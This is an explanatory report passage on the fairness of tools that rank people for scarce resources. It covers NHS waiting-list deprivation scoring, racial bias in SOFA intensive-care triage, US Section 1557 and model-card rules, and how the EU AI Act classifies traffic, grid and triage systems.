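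The hospital trust University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire built the Health Equity and Referral to Treatment tool, or HEARTT, in response. The trust's medical director, Kiran Patel, writes that HEARTT ranks patients by need, using clinical, social and demographic information along with waiting time. The trust announced that the tool had won a Health Service Journal award and that the judges had praised it for turning national policy into practice.

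There appears to be no clear public account of how much each factor counts, who approved the weights, or how waits changed for poorer patients. The King's Fund lists HEARTT as a use of AI, but the listing doesn't show whether a learned model or a fixed formula sets a patient's place on the waiting list.

Barnsley's WHaLES tool, which builds on HEARTT, has a clearer method. It gives each patient points for factors associated with poor access to planned care, up to a maximum in each category, and suggests an order for booking operations. The local deprivation index is an important factor, according to the Yorkshire and Humber Public Health Network. The designers intended the tool to protect clinical priorities and national waiting-time standards. Hospitals can customise it, so the same patient could rank differently under another hospital's settings.

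The effect of such points is easiest to understand in weeks. Suppose a hospital ranks patients with the same clinical urgency by

$$S=bT+cD,$$

where $T$ is the number of weeks waited, $D$ is 1 for someone from a deprived area and 0 for anyone else, and $b$ and $c$ are priority weights. A patient from a deprived area then goes ahead of anyone who has waited up to $c/b$ weeks longer. With one point per week and ten for deprivation, that is a ten-week advantage. If the score also included clinical urgency, the hospital would need to check that ten points for an address couldn't outweigh a serious clinical difference.

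Patel writes that the trust reduced waiting times for everyone as well as addressing inequality. Changing the order of the waiting list can't shorten everyone's wait by itself. Suppose 100 patients need similar operations, the hospital can do ten a week, and 20 of the patients live in deprived areas. If those 20 are spread evenly through the list, everyone waits 5.5 weeks on average. Moving them to the front cuts their average to 1.5 weeks and raises it to 6.5 for the other 80. Waits can fall for everyone only if the hospital also does more operations, wastes fewer slots or has fewer patients to treat.

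### Should disadvantage raise a patient's place?

Supporters of extra points can argue that ranking patients by time on the list isn't neutral, because it ignores the delay before referral. A patient who struggles to see a family doctor may join the list later, with a more advanced condition, and then lose time again by missing an appointment. Extra points could compensate for the delay before referral.

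There is also a medical argument for considering deprivation when prioritising patients. According to the Coventry award citation in HSJ, earlier planned care can prevent emergency treatment and deterioration among the most vulnerable patients. When two patients have the same diagnosis, treating the one likely to get worse faster can reduce total harm. Deprivation would here be a proxy for medical risk, and the hospital could test whether it predicts deterioration after accounting for the clinical information it already has.

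The main objection to deprivation points is that two people in equal pain have an equal claim to treatment, so the one who has waited longer should go first. A patient who loses a place to someone from a poorer area did nothing to cause the inequality. The deprivation index also describes small areas rather than individuals, so it can favour a well-off patient in a poor district over a poor patient in a rich one. If the hospital already gives points for other illnesses or disability, deprivation points may count some of the same disadvantage twice.

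Extra points may also address the wrong problem, since an earlier operation date won't help someone who has no transport to hospital. The King's Fund gives examples of hospitals that reduce missed appointments or help patients stay healthy while they wait. These measures can shorten or ease some patients' waits without pushing others back, but they use money and staff that could have gone elsewhere.

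Samorani's remedy is easier to defend than deprivation points because it removes an extra wait that the scheduling program created, and stops once Black patients' average wait equals everyone else's. A fixed ten-week advantage could continue after the original gap had closed.

Hospitals could fix this by tying the points to a measured gap. If patients from deprived areas wait three weeks longer than others for the same operation at the same urgency, the advantage should start at no more than three weeks and shrink as the gap does. Hospitals would need evidence that these patients join the list later or deteriorate faster to justify a larger advantage. They should also track emergency admissions among the patients they move down the list.

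Outsiders can already check part of this, because waiting-time figures for individual trusts are now broken down by deprivation. *Data breaks down gap in NHS waiting times based on depravation* (Morgan, 2025) reports that at the end of June 2025 the neighbouring South Warwickshire trust had England's widest gap between richer and poorer areas in waits of over a year. Comparing how the gap changed at the two trusts after Coventry introduced HEARTT would be a useful first test, although the trusts differ in size and the patients they treat. Publishing the weights would let patients check how many weeks their address had added to or taken off their wait.

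## Scoring patients for intensive care, and the US discrimination rules

Losing an intensive-care bed is more dangerous than losing a place on a surgical waiting list, because the patient may die within hours. American states have written crisis standards of care, which are plans for rationing beds and ventilators when a disaster causes a shortage. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) reports that all these plans abandon "first come, first served" and give priority to the patients most likely to survive. The usual triage score is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA.

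### From six organs to a priority band

SOFA gives between 0 and 4 points for each of six organ systems, so the total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means a sicker patient. It is a fixed formula that staff can work out on paper. Intensive-care specialists drew it up in the 1990s to describe how ill patients were, and states later adopted it for choosing between them. An invented patient might score as follows:

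| Organ system | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Blood oxygen ratio (PaO₂/FiO₂) of 180, on breathing support | 3 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine of 2.4 mg/dL | 2 |
| Circulation | Mean blood pressure of 65 mmHg, no drugs to raise it | 1 |
| Clotting | 120,000 platelets per microlitre | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin of 0.8 mg/dL | 0 |
| Brain | Fully alert, 15 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale | 0 |
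| **Total** | | **7** |

State plans then sort the scores into priority bands. Miller and colleagues compare three widely imitated versions:

| Plan | First band | Second | Third | Fourth | Patient with 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8 | 9–11 | 12 or more | Second band |
| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more | – | First band |
| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 | 12–14 | 15 or more | First band |

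In a severe shortage, hospitals would have beds only for patients in the first band. This patient would qualify in New York and Maryland but not in Pennsylvania. With healthy kidneys, the patient would score 5 and qualify in all three states.

A state task force on medical ethics wrote New York's plan, and university researchers developed the other two. The Pennsylvania and Maryland versions also lower the priority of patients with serious chronic illnesses. The plans' designers set the bands, and hospital staff calculate and apply the score, so no machine learning is involved.

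### Activations and disability complaints

Arizona activated its crisis standards in June 2020 and Idaho in September 2021. Alaska activated its standards for 20 health facilities in October 2021. Activation allows hospitals to ration care, but it doesn't show that anyone used a SOFA score to refuse a patient a ventilator. Hospitals can delay that decision by moving patients to wherever there is room. Miller and colleagues doubt that hospitals would do this freely, because Los Angeles County came close to activating its standards without such transfers.

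In 2020, disability organisations filed complaints about several plans with the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Alabama withdrew an older plan that had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with profound intellectual disabilities or moderate to severe dementia. Pennsylvania removed criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities. Utah stopped considering long-term life expectancy and told staff to adjust the score where a patient's existing disability would distort it.

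The Utah change matters because SOFA counts a lifelong problem the same as a new one. Someone who has never been able to speak can lose four of the 15 points on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which adds two points to the SOFA score. With that disability, the hypothetical patient would score 9 instead of 7 and fall into Pennsylvania's third band, although the illness was no worse.

### Different death rates at the same score

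These complaints concerned disability, but Miller and colleagues also found that the score overstated Black patients' risk of death. They examined records from 118 American hospitals for 2014 and 2015, covering 95,197 intensive-care stays by white patients and 16,688 by Black patients. Both groups had a median score of 4, but in Pennsylvania's first band, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients.

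To estimate how many this would affect, Miller and colleagues raised the cut-off for Black patients until both groups had the same death rate, adjusted for differences between hospitals, among those who qualified for a bed. This took two extra points. The change would give a bed to these additional Black patients:

| Plan | Beds for first band only | Beds for first two bands | Beds for first three bands |
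|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 2,601 (15.6%) | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) |
| New York | 1,501 (9.0%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |
| Maryland | 1,086 (6.5%) | 379 (2.3%) | – |

*Share of all 16,688 stays by Black patients*

Even the 2.3% is serious, because it amounts to more than half of the 669 stays by Black patients that Pennsylvania's plan would exclude in a mild shortage.

But the 15.6% probably overstates how many Black patients the score misjudged. In the published counts, 9.4% of Black patients with scores of 6 or 7 died, compared with 11.1% of white patients. Among white patients with a score of 8, 16.6% died. Judging by how quickly deaths rise with the score, the racial gap at 6 or 7 is equivalent to about half a point. The comparison doesn't adjust for hospital. Doing so could widen the gap, but probably not to two points.

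The difference arises because Miller and colleagues equalise the average death rate of everyone who gets a bed. Under their adjustment, a Black patient with 7 points would go ahead of a white patient with 6 whose chance of survival might be just as good. The same conflict between group and individual fairness arises at a road junction, but in intensive care the patient who loses priority may die.

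Age explains some of the gap, because the Black patients were almost eight years younger on average. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than white patients with the same score. The difference shrank to 1% after the researchers adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis.

### Evidence from COVID patients

Miller and colleagues used records from before COVID, and early reports suggested that Black and white patients in hospital with the disease survived equally often. Later studies found that Black COVID patients had higher scores. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* analysed 2,320 patients in the Yale New Haven system and found that the 617 Black patients had greater odds than white patients of scoring 6 or more. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also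 found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in deaths or intensive care admissions. If a hospital had applied Pennsylvania's bands to those patients, more Black patients would have lost priority even though they were not significantly more likely to die.

In a study of 2,648 COVID patients in the north-eastern United States, *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, age predicted death better than SOFA did. When one patient who died and one who survived were chosen at random, the one who died was older about 80% of the time.

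An audit can miss the racial problem if it checks only what share of each group falls into each band. Miller and colleagues cite a study of two hospitals that compared these shares and found no disparity. In their own data, the shares were also similar, with 66.9% of Black stays and 68.0% of white stays in Pennsylvania's first band. They found the problem by comparing survival between the groups within each band.

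### Scores learned from data

Instead of being designed by hand, a score can be fitted to the records of past patients. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* (2021) tested two such scores, APACHE IVa and the Oxford Acute Severity of Illness Score. APACHE IVa is a statistical model with many more inputs than SOFA. The Oxford score's developers used machine learning to choose its inputs and points.

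APACHE IVa and the Oxford score each ranked patients about equally well in every group. In pairs of Black patients where one died and the other survived, APACHE IVa gave the higher risk to the patient who died in 87% of pairs, compared with 86% for white patients. The Oxford score did so in 75% of pairs for Black patients and 76% for white patients.

But a model can rank patients correctly within each group and still exaggerate one group's risk. Suppose two Black patients have true risks of 10% and 20%, and the model predicts 15% and 30%. Their order is correct, but a white patient whose true and predicted risk is 25% would go ahead of the second Black patient, whose true risk is lower. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* (2026) summarises evidence from 166,751 intensive-care patients that SOFA, APACHE IVa and the Oxford score consistently predicted too many deaths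 among Black and Hispanic patients. Fitting a score to data therefore didn't remove the bias. A newer model might do better, but a hospital would need to check its predicted risks against actual deaths in each group.

### Changing the score

One proposal is to remove or adjust the kidney component. It measures creatinine, which is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients with equally good kidney function. Miller and colleagues found that Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than white patients with the same kidney score. Dropping the component would lower the invented patient's score from 7 points to 5, but it would also discard information about real kidney failure. The clotting component has the opposite error, because Black patients had 9% higher odds of death at the same clotting score. Without the kidney points, the clotting points could make the total score underestimate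 Black patients' risk.

A more precise correction would count only the rise in creatinine above the patient's usual level. This would also help people with long-standing kidney disease, who get a worse ordinary score because of a problem they had before the emergency. But hospitals would need an earlier test result, and poorer patients are more likely to have gaps in their records.

Another option is to add age to the score. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, using records from 22 hospitals, where 90% of the critically ill patients had COVID. Since Black patients in intensive care are younger on average, counting age would tend to raise their priority. But it would systematically lower the priority of older people, including those who are otherwise healthy, and age is a protected characteristic under federal health law.

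### Lotteries and reserved beds

Other proposals keep the score unchanged but give it less influence. A lottery, for example, would give every patient with a reasonable chance of survival equal odds of getting a bed. Supporters argue that SOFA is too imprecise to justify fine distinctions, especially as a patient's score can change enough within hours to alter the decision.

The objection to a lottery is that it saves fewer people. Suppose 150 patients need 100 beds, and 100 of them are in Pennsylvania's first band and 50 in its second. In Miller and colleagues' data, 3.6% of patients in the first band and 12.2% in the second died. At those rates, if nobody survives without a bed, strict priority saves 96.4 people on average and a lottery saves 93.5. The lottery saves about three fewer people, but gives patients in the second band a two-in-three chance of a bed instead of none.

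The estimate that the lottery would save fewer people than strict priority depends on an assumption about who would survive without a bed, which can't be tested with SOFA scores. SOFA helps predict who survives with treatment, but the benefit of a bed is how much it improves a patient's chance of survival. If one in ten of the first-band patients would survive without a bed, and none of the second-band patients would, the lottery would save as many people as strict priority.

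A fair score also can't correct for a community that falls ill more often. Miller and colleagues discuss reserving some beds for people from disadvantaged postcodes and using the triage score only within each group. They also mention the Social Vulnerability Index, which the US National Academies proposed as a tiebreaker for vaccines. Because 68% of the stays in their study fell into Pennsylvania's first band, many patients would tie, and in a severe shortage the index could decide most of the contested cases. Like England's deprivation index, it describes neighbourhoods rather than individual patients.

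### What Section 1557 requires

According to the National Law Review, the complaints about crisis plans also alerted the federal civil rights office to possible bias in states' use of AI, which led it to write a rule on decision tools. "AI" is a misleading term for a score that staff can add up by hand, and the rule covers more than AI.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS added 45 CFR 92.210, which applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as any "automated or non-automated" tool that supports clinical decision-making, so it covers a paper SOFA form as well as a neural network. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, regulates emergency triage only when AI does it.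 Nearly every American hospital has to comply with the US rule because Medicare payments now count as federal assistance, as the law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024) sets out three duties:

- **No discrimination:** A hospital must not discriminate through its use of a tool. This has applied since July 2024.
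- **Identification:** It must make reasonable, continuing efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability.
- **Mitigation:** For each tool it finds, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

Hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the second and third duties. The rule doesn't define "reasonable efforts", set a maximum gap between groups or require anyone to publish test results.

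It also has a large gap, because on a plain reading the duty to identify and mitigate depends on the tool's inputs and so misses bias in its outputs. None of SOFA's six inputs measures race, so the racial bias that Miller and colleagues found wouldn't trigger that duty. Adding age to the score would trigger it, even if that made the score more accurate and reduced the racial gap. Similarly, the Chicago discharge model used postcode, which is a proxy for race but doesn't measure it. The general ban still applies to both tools, but these provisions don't require the hospital to look for the problem.

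### Where bed management falls

The regulation doesn't mention beds. Its test is whether the tool supports a clinical decision, and the explanation that HHS published with the rule excludes patient scheduling, billing, facilities management and staffing. Applied to the hospital systems discussed so far, the test gives these results:

| Use | Does 92.210 apply? |
|---|---|
| SOFA score that decides who gets an intensive-care bed | Yes |
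| Discharge alert that helps a doctor decide whether a patient can go home | Yes |
| Severity score that helps choose which patient to transfer | Yes |
| Forecast that ranks patients for a case manager's help | Arguable |
| Forecast of total discharges for planning staff and cleaning | No |
| No-show model for double-booking appointments | Probably not, because it is scheduling |

Bed management therefore includes both administrative and clinical decisions, and the same software can be used for both. A manager who uses a forecast of 40 discharges to decide how many nurses to call in is making an administrative decision, but staff who use the individual predictions behind that total to decide who can leave intensive care are making a clinical one.

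Ranking patients for case management is the hardest use to classify. Choosing whose nursing-home place to arrange first looks like administration, and the hospital could argue that a doctor still makes every medical decision. But the ranking affects how long patients stay in hospital and what support they get when they leave. The case for treating it as part of patient care seems stronger when the ranking draws on medical records and changes an individual's care, although the text of the rules doesn't settle the question.

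Excluding scheduling is harder to defend, since predictive overbooking can make Black patients wait longer. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still applies to scheduling, because it covers all of a hospital's or clinic's operations. But a clinic has no specific duty under 92.210 to look for the scheduling inputs that might cause a disparity.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The tool rule was still in the federal code in July 2026. In October 2025, a court had struck down other parts of the 2024 regulations, those that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to a notice from HHS (2026). A settlement proposed in August 2026 would remove the community integration provisions from a separate disability rule but leave the rest of that rule in place, according to the National Health Law Program's *Statement of National Disability Organizations on the Department of Justice's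 Proposed Resolution* (2026).

In July 2026, HHS made a bigger change for racial bias by ending disparate-impact liability under Title VI, the federal ban on racial discrimination by organisations that receive public money. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. SOFA is a clear example, because nobody has shown that its designers meant to disadvantage Black patients. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that the change took effect immediately and without public comment. The change followed a 2025 executive order against such liability throughout federal law, which the Justice Department cited when it changed its own rules (Federal Register, 2025).

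Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so it is unclear how much of the tool rule still applies to unintended racial gaps. At the least, a patient can't expect the current civil rights office to pursue a complaint about one. Disability complaints rest on different laws, which the Title VI change doesn't amend, so a challenge like those of 2020 would have a better chance.

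There appears to be no public enforcement case under 92.210. The civil rights office does use Section 1557 in other areas. In September 2026, HHS announced that Duke University's medical school admissions had violated Section 1557 and Title VI. A hospital that raised the SOFA cut-off only for Black patients would be using race openly and could face a legal challenge. Correcting for a patient's usual creatinine level would be legally safer, because the same rule would apply to everyone.

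When the office finds discrimination, it can order a hospital to take remedial action, including for people who are no longer its patients. Such action does little for someone who was refused a ventilator, so testing the score before a crisis is much more useful.

### The end of model cards

Hospitals that want to test a predictive tool need to know how it works. From January 2025, federally certified record systems had to give users 31 pieces of information about each tool, including its purpose, training data, performance and known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the risks and, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, disclose whether the tool used certain demographic or social data. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures,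 known as "model cards", to nutrition labels and wrote to the agency about its plan to drop them.

The agency, HHS's health-technology office (ONC), went ahead in October 2026 with a final rule, HTI-5, that removes both the model cards and the risk-management duty. The rule also cuts 14 of the 60 certification criteria and revises seven, which officials expect to save $1.5 billion in total (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of it takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*). The model-card requirement was therefore still in force in early December 2026, with a few weeks left.

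When ONC proposed the change, it argued that nobody had shown the cards to be clinically useful, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The criticism is fair, since a list of 31 facts may go unread on a busy ward. But the requirement was less than two years old, and doctors weren't the only people who could use the cards. A hospital's compliance staff could check a card to see whether a tool used age or race, which Section 92.210 requires them to find out.

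Hospitals will still have that duty after the developers' duty ends. A large hospital can require the same information in its contract or test the tool on its own patients. At a small hospital, a "reasonable effort" could come to mean only asking the vendor and accepting the answer.

Patients and outside researchers lose less, because the rule required developers to show the cards only to users. Outsiders can examine SOFA because its formula is public and Miller and colleagues could test it on a shared database of anonymised hospital records. To audit a commercial score in the same way, researchers would need each patient's score, race, age and outcome. Neither the model-card rule nor Section 92.210 has ever required hospitals to release those records.

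## What the EU AI Act and other general rules require of audits

Unlike the American rule on hospital decision tools, the EU's AI Act covers only AI, but it applies to roads and power grids as well as hospitals. Most of its duties fall on "high-risk" systems. Software that controls traffic or electricity is high-risk if it protects people from physical harm or could cause such harm by failing. This classification doesn't depend on how the software distributes waiting time or power cuts.

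A law called the Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. A table of percentages like the one that divides power cuts among Texas utilities infers nothing, so it falls outside the Act. The hand-written rules of SCATS and Minnesota's ramp meters probably fall outside it too.

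### When a traffic light is a safety component

Point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that serves as a "safety component" in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as performance or convenience, don't qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

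The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the old definition risked labelling too many systems high-risk. It also lets the provider, the company or body that develops the system, define the system's intended purpose. A company that sells a signal controller "to reduce delay" therefore has a better chance of avoiding the high-risk label than one that sells it "to prevent collisions", although it would still have to show that a failure wouldn't hurt anyone.

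The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) gives examples of high-risk AI, including systems that monitor traffic and adjust the lights, and systems that exchange data with road users and give some of them priority. The second description closely fits the Dutch and Flemish smart lights. The Commission considers these systems high-risk because a malfunction could cause crashes, gridlock or delays to ambulances.

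A platform that analyses traffic flow without directly changing the lights is not high-risk. That would exclude a service like Google's Green Light, because an engineer has to enter each new timing. The same five-second change in signal timing could come from a high-risk system in one city and an unregulated one in another. The distinction makes some sense for crashes, since an engineer may notice a dangerous plan, but less for fairness, because an engineer who approves timings without checking how long pedestrians wait adds no protection for them.

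The draft guidelines classify the traffic-light examples as high-risk, although they include backup safeguards among the factors authorities should consider. Signal controllers normally have a separate safeguard against conflicting green lights, so an operator might also object that its lights can't cause a crash.

The Commission's draft also limits point 2 to operators that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, calls this a "narrow gateway". Two Dutch cities with identical traffic lights could correctly label them differently if the government had identified only one of the road authorities as critical. Operators don't have to tell their suppliers whether they have this status, so residents may have no way to find out either.

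### Does load shedding qualify?

An AI program that switched feeders off by itself during a shortage would almost certainly be a safety component, because its purpose would be to stop the grid from collapsing and a mistake could black out a whole region or a hospital.

A program that only proposes a list of feeders to control-room staff is harder to classify, because the Commission's examples conflict. The draft includes software that detects anomalies and supports decisions about "power load distribution, grid stability, or shutdown procedures". But it excludes software that warns operators of a coming outage so that they can switch loads, because the warning only adds to their options. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances over periods such as 15 minutes, although the Commission accepts that errors in them can affect grid stability.

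The better test is whether staff could realistically catch a mistake. Nobody can check a list of several hundred feeders in the nine minutes the Texas operators had, so if the list were wrong, staff would probably cut power to the wrong feeders. The amended Act supports this reading because it includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if its stated purpose is efficiency.

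| System | High-risk under point 2? |
|---|---|
| Hand-written table that divides cuts among utilities | No, not AI |
| Learned controller that changes traffic lights itself | Yes |
| Service that proposes timings for an engineer to enter | No |
| AI that switches feeders off automatically | Yes |
| AI that proposes feeders for staff to switch off | Arguable |
| Forecast of electricity demand | No |

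*Assuming that the operator is a critical entity*

Software that only made power cuts fairer wouldn't qualify, because the draft excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as the infringement of rights. If a utility bought one program to decide how much power to cut and another to spread the cuts evenly among districts, only the first would have to meet the Act's requirements.

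### Triage, medical devices and beds

For hospitals, point 5 of Annex III covers AI for emergency patient triage, along with AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for ambulances. It applies even if the AI is not a safety component and the hospital is not a critical entity. A model that ranks people arriving at an emergency department clearly fits. A learned score used to choose patients for intensive care during a disaster probably would too, but a SOFA score calculated on paper would not.

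Point 5 also covers AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. One European Commission example is a system that checks people's eligibility for a preventive screening, such as a mammogram, and suggests whom to invite. Another is software that recommends which applications for healthcare need a closer examination. This software counts as high-risk even though a case handler decides whether to forward the application, because its assessment is a decisive step towards getting care. With traffic lights, by contrast, human approval seems to take the system out of the Act.

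A separate rule makes AI high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. A discharge alert could qualify if its maker intends it to inform doctors' decisions about treatment. If software is both a medical device and an emergency triage system, its maker has to follow the procedure in device law.

Bed management falls between these categories:

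- A forecast of total discharges is outside, because it doesn't assess any patient's eligibility or urgency.
- A model that ranks patients for a case manager's help, as in Chicago, is probably outside. The patients already have beds, and the model affects how long they stay. A lawyer could argue that the case manager's help is itself a healthcare service, but the ranking still doesn't decide who is eligible for it.
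- A no-show model for double-booking is probably outside for a similar reason, since every patient keeps an appointment.
- A model that decides which emergency patients get the last intensive-care beds is probably high-risk.

The Act therefore covers decisions about who gets care more clearly than decisions about who waits for it. That leaves out much of the unfairness found in hospitals so far, including the longer waits that overbooking caused for Black patients in simulations.

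Providers of systems on the Annex III list can sometimes avoid the high-risk label by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles individuals, as a model that predicts each patient's health would.

### What the provider has to do

The Act divides the work between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke sets out, the main steps are:

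1. The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduces them. It tests the system against measures and thresholds that it has set in advance.
2. It checks the training data for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must suit the place and the people the system will serve.
3. It builds in automatic logging. The deployer keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.
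4. It designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it. The deployer assigns trained staff with the authority to do so.
5. It assesses whether the system meets these requirements, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity.

Some of these duties address failures from earlier cases. Providers have to pay particular attention to biases when a system's outputs influence its future inputs. If a discharge model like Chicago's were classed as high-risk, a provider in Europe would have to check whether retraining could widen the gap between districts. The Act also requires staff to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

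The Act requires a way to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". For a traffic light, that could mean returning to a fixed timing plan. In load shedding, the power cuts must continue after the program stops, so staff would need a tested list ready for making them manually.

Testing is the weakest step for fairness because the Act doesn't set the thresholds. A controller could meet its provider's limits on signal faults and detection errors while pedestrians wait 40 seconds and drivers 10. The provider has to consider fundamental rights, but it is far from clear that a long wait at a crossing infringes one.

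The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. An auditor could compare one winter's power cuts with the next only if the operator had kept its logs for longer. The Act requires logs to record events relevant to risks and monitoring, but it doesn't specifically require a record of who waited and for how long.

For every use in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include roads, grids and triage, the provider does the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, unless the system is also a regulated product such as a medical device. This self-assessment isn't an audit in the sense that Birhane and colleagues use, because it isn't independent. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* lists "independent conformity assessments" among the duties for high-risk systems, which is misleading for roads, grids and triage. The Commission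 can later require outside assessment, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough assessors.

### Exemptions for roads and grids

Even when a traffic or grid system is high-risk, the Act exempts it from several of the duties that would help outsiders check its fairness:

| | Roads and grids (point 2) | Emergency triage (point 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental-rights impact assessment | No | Yes, by public bodies and private providers of public services |
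| Registration | National | EU database |
| Right to an explanation of a decision | No | Yes, if it significantly affects the person |
| Outside assessment before use | No | Only if it is a medical device that needs one |

The rights assessment in Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring deployers to identify who loses out from an allocation. Before first use, the deployer must describe which groups the system is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must then send the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

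A utility that used AI to choose which feeders to cut would be exempt from all of this. Even a power cut that works exactly as planned can leave some neighbourhoods dark for days, which weakens the argument that physical safety should come first because a failing grid endangers everyone. The AI system's provider must still manage risks to fundamental rights, but it may not know which feeders serve poor districts or which homes have someone on a ventilator. The utility could find this out much more easily.

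National registration has a similar weakness. Article 49 requires it for road and grid systems but doesn't specify what the register must contain or whether the public can read it. Oddly, on a plain reading, a provider that claims an exemption because its listed system poses no significant risk must register it in the EU database, while a provider that accepts that its grid system is high-risk registers it only nationally.

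### Who can look inside, and what follows

Anyone who thinks an operator has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. A resident who faces long waits at a crossing could complain, but would need to identify a duty the operator had broken, and the Act sets no maximum wait.

National equality bodies, which enforce non-discrimination law, have stronger powers. They can request the documents they need about a high-risk system through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents aren't enough to establish whether someone's rights have been infringed, the equality body can ask for a technical test. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely.

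This is the Act's most promising route to a fairness audit, and it covers roads and grids despite their other exemptions. An equality body could, for example, ask whether a learned signal controller gives people with walking difficulties enough time to cross. A complaint that drivers get shorter waits than pedestrians would be harder to bring, because being a pedestrian isn't a protected characteristic. The public might never see the results, since the equality body must keep what it obtains confidential, including trade secrets and information that affects public security.

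A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. But public bodies run most traffic lights, and each country decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined. The Act doesn't list skipping the rights assessment among the breaches with a €15 million maximum, so that penalty also depends on national law.

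### A start date in December 2027

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

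Systems already in use when the requirements start to apply get more time to comply. If a city starts using an AI signal controller in November 2027, the provider and the city have until 2 August 2030. A private grid company's program that is in use before the December 2027 deadline may never have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Operators therefore have some reason to install systems early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system fairer.

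The classification guidelines are late as well. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but the Commission published only a draft, on 19 May (European Commission, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). Consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year (Secure Privacy, *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*). The draft predates the new definition of a safety component, so the final version will have to be consistent with it.

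The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that the guidelines will not be binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still start from them. A utility that disagreed with an example would need to justify its position in writing.

### Britain and the United States

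Britain relies mainly on a duty that applies whether or not AI is used. Under section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, public authorities must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to protect its trade secrets didn't excuse the force. A council buying a traffic controller or an NHS trust buying a bed forecast likewise can't rely on the supplier's assurances alone.

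However, "due regard" is a duty to investigate and consider, and doesn't guarantee a particular result. Income isn't a protected characteristic, so a gap between rich and poor districts matters under this duty only if it also affects a protected group, such as an ethnic minority or disabled people.

Central government departments also publish descriptions of their tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Councils, which run most local traffic lights, can choose whether to take part. In guidance issued in May 2025, the energy regulator, Ofgem, asked companies to use AI safely, securely, fairly and sustainably. The guidance created no new legal duties and set no numerical test of fairness, so a network company can't be measured against it the way a traffic signal can be measured against a 60-second cap on waiting time.

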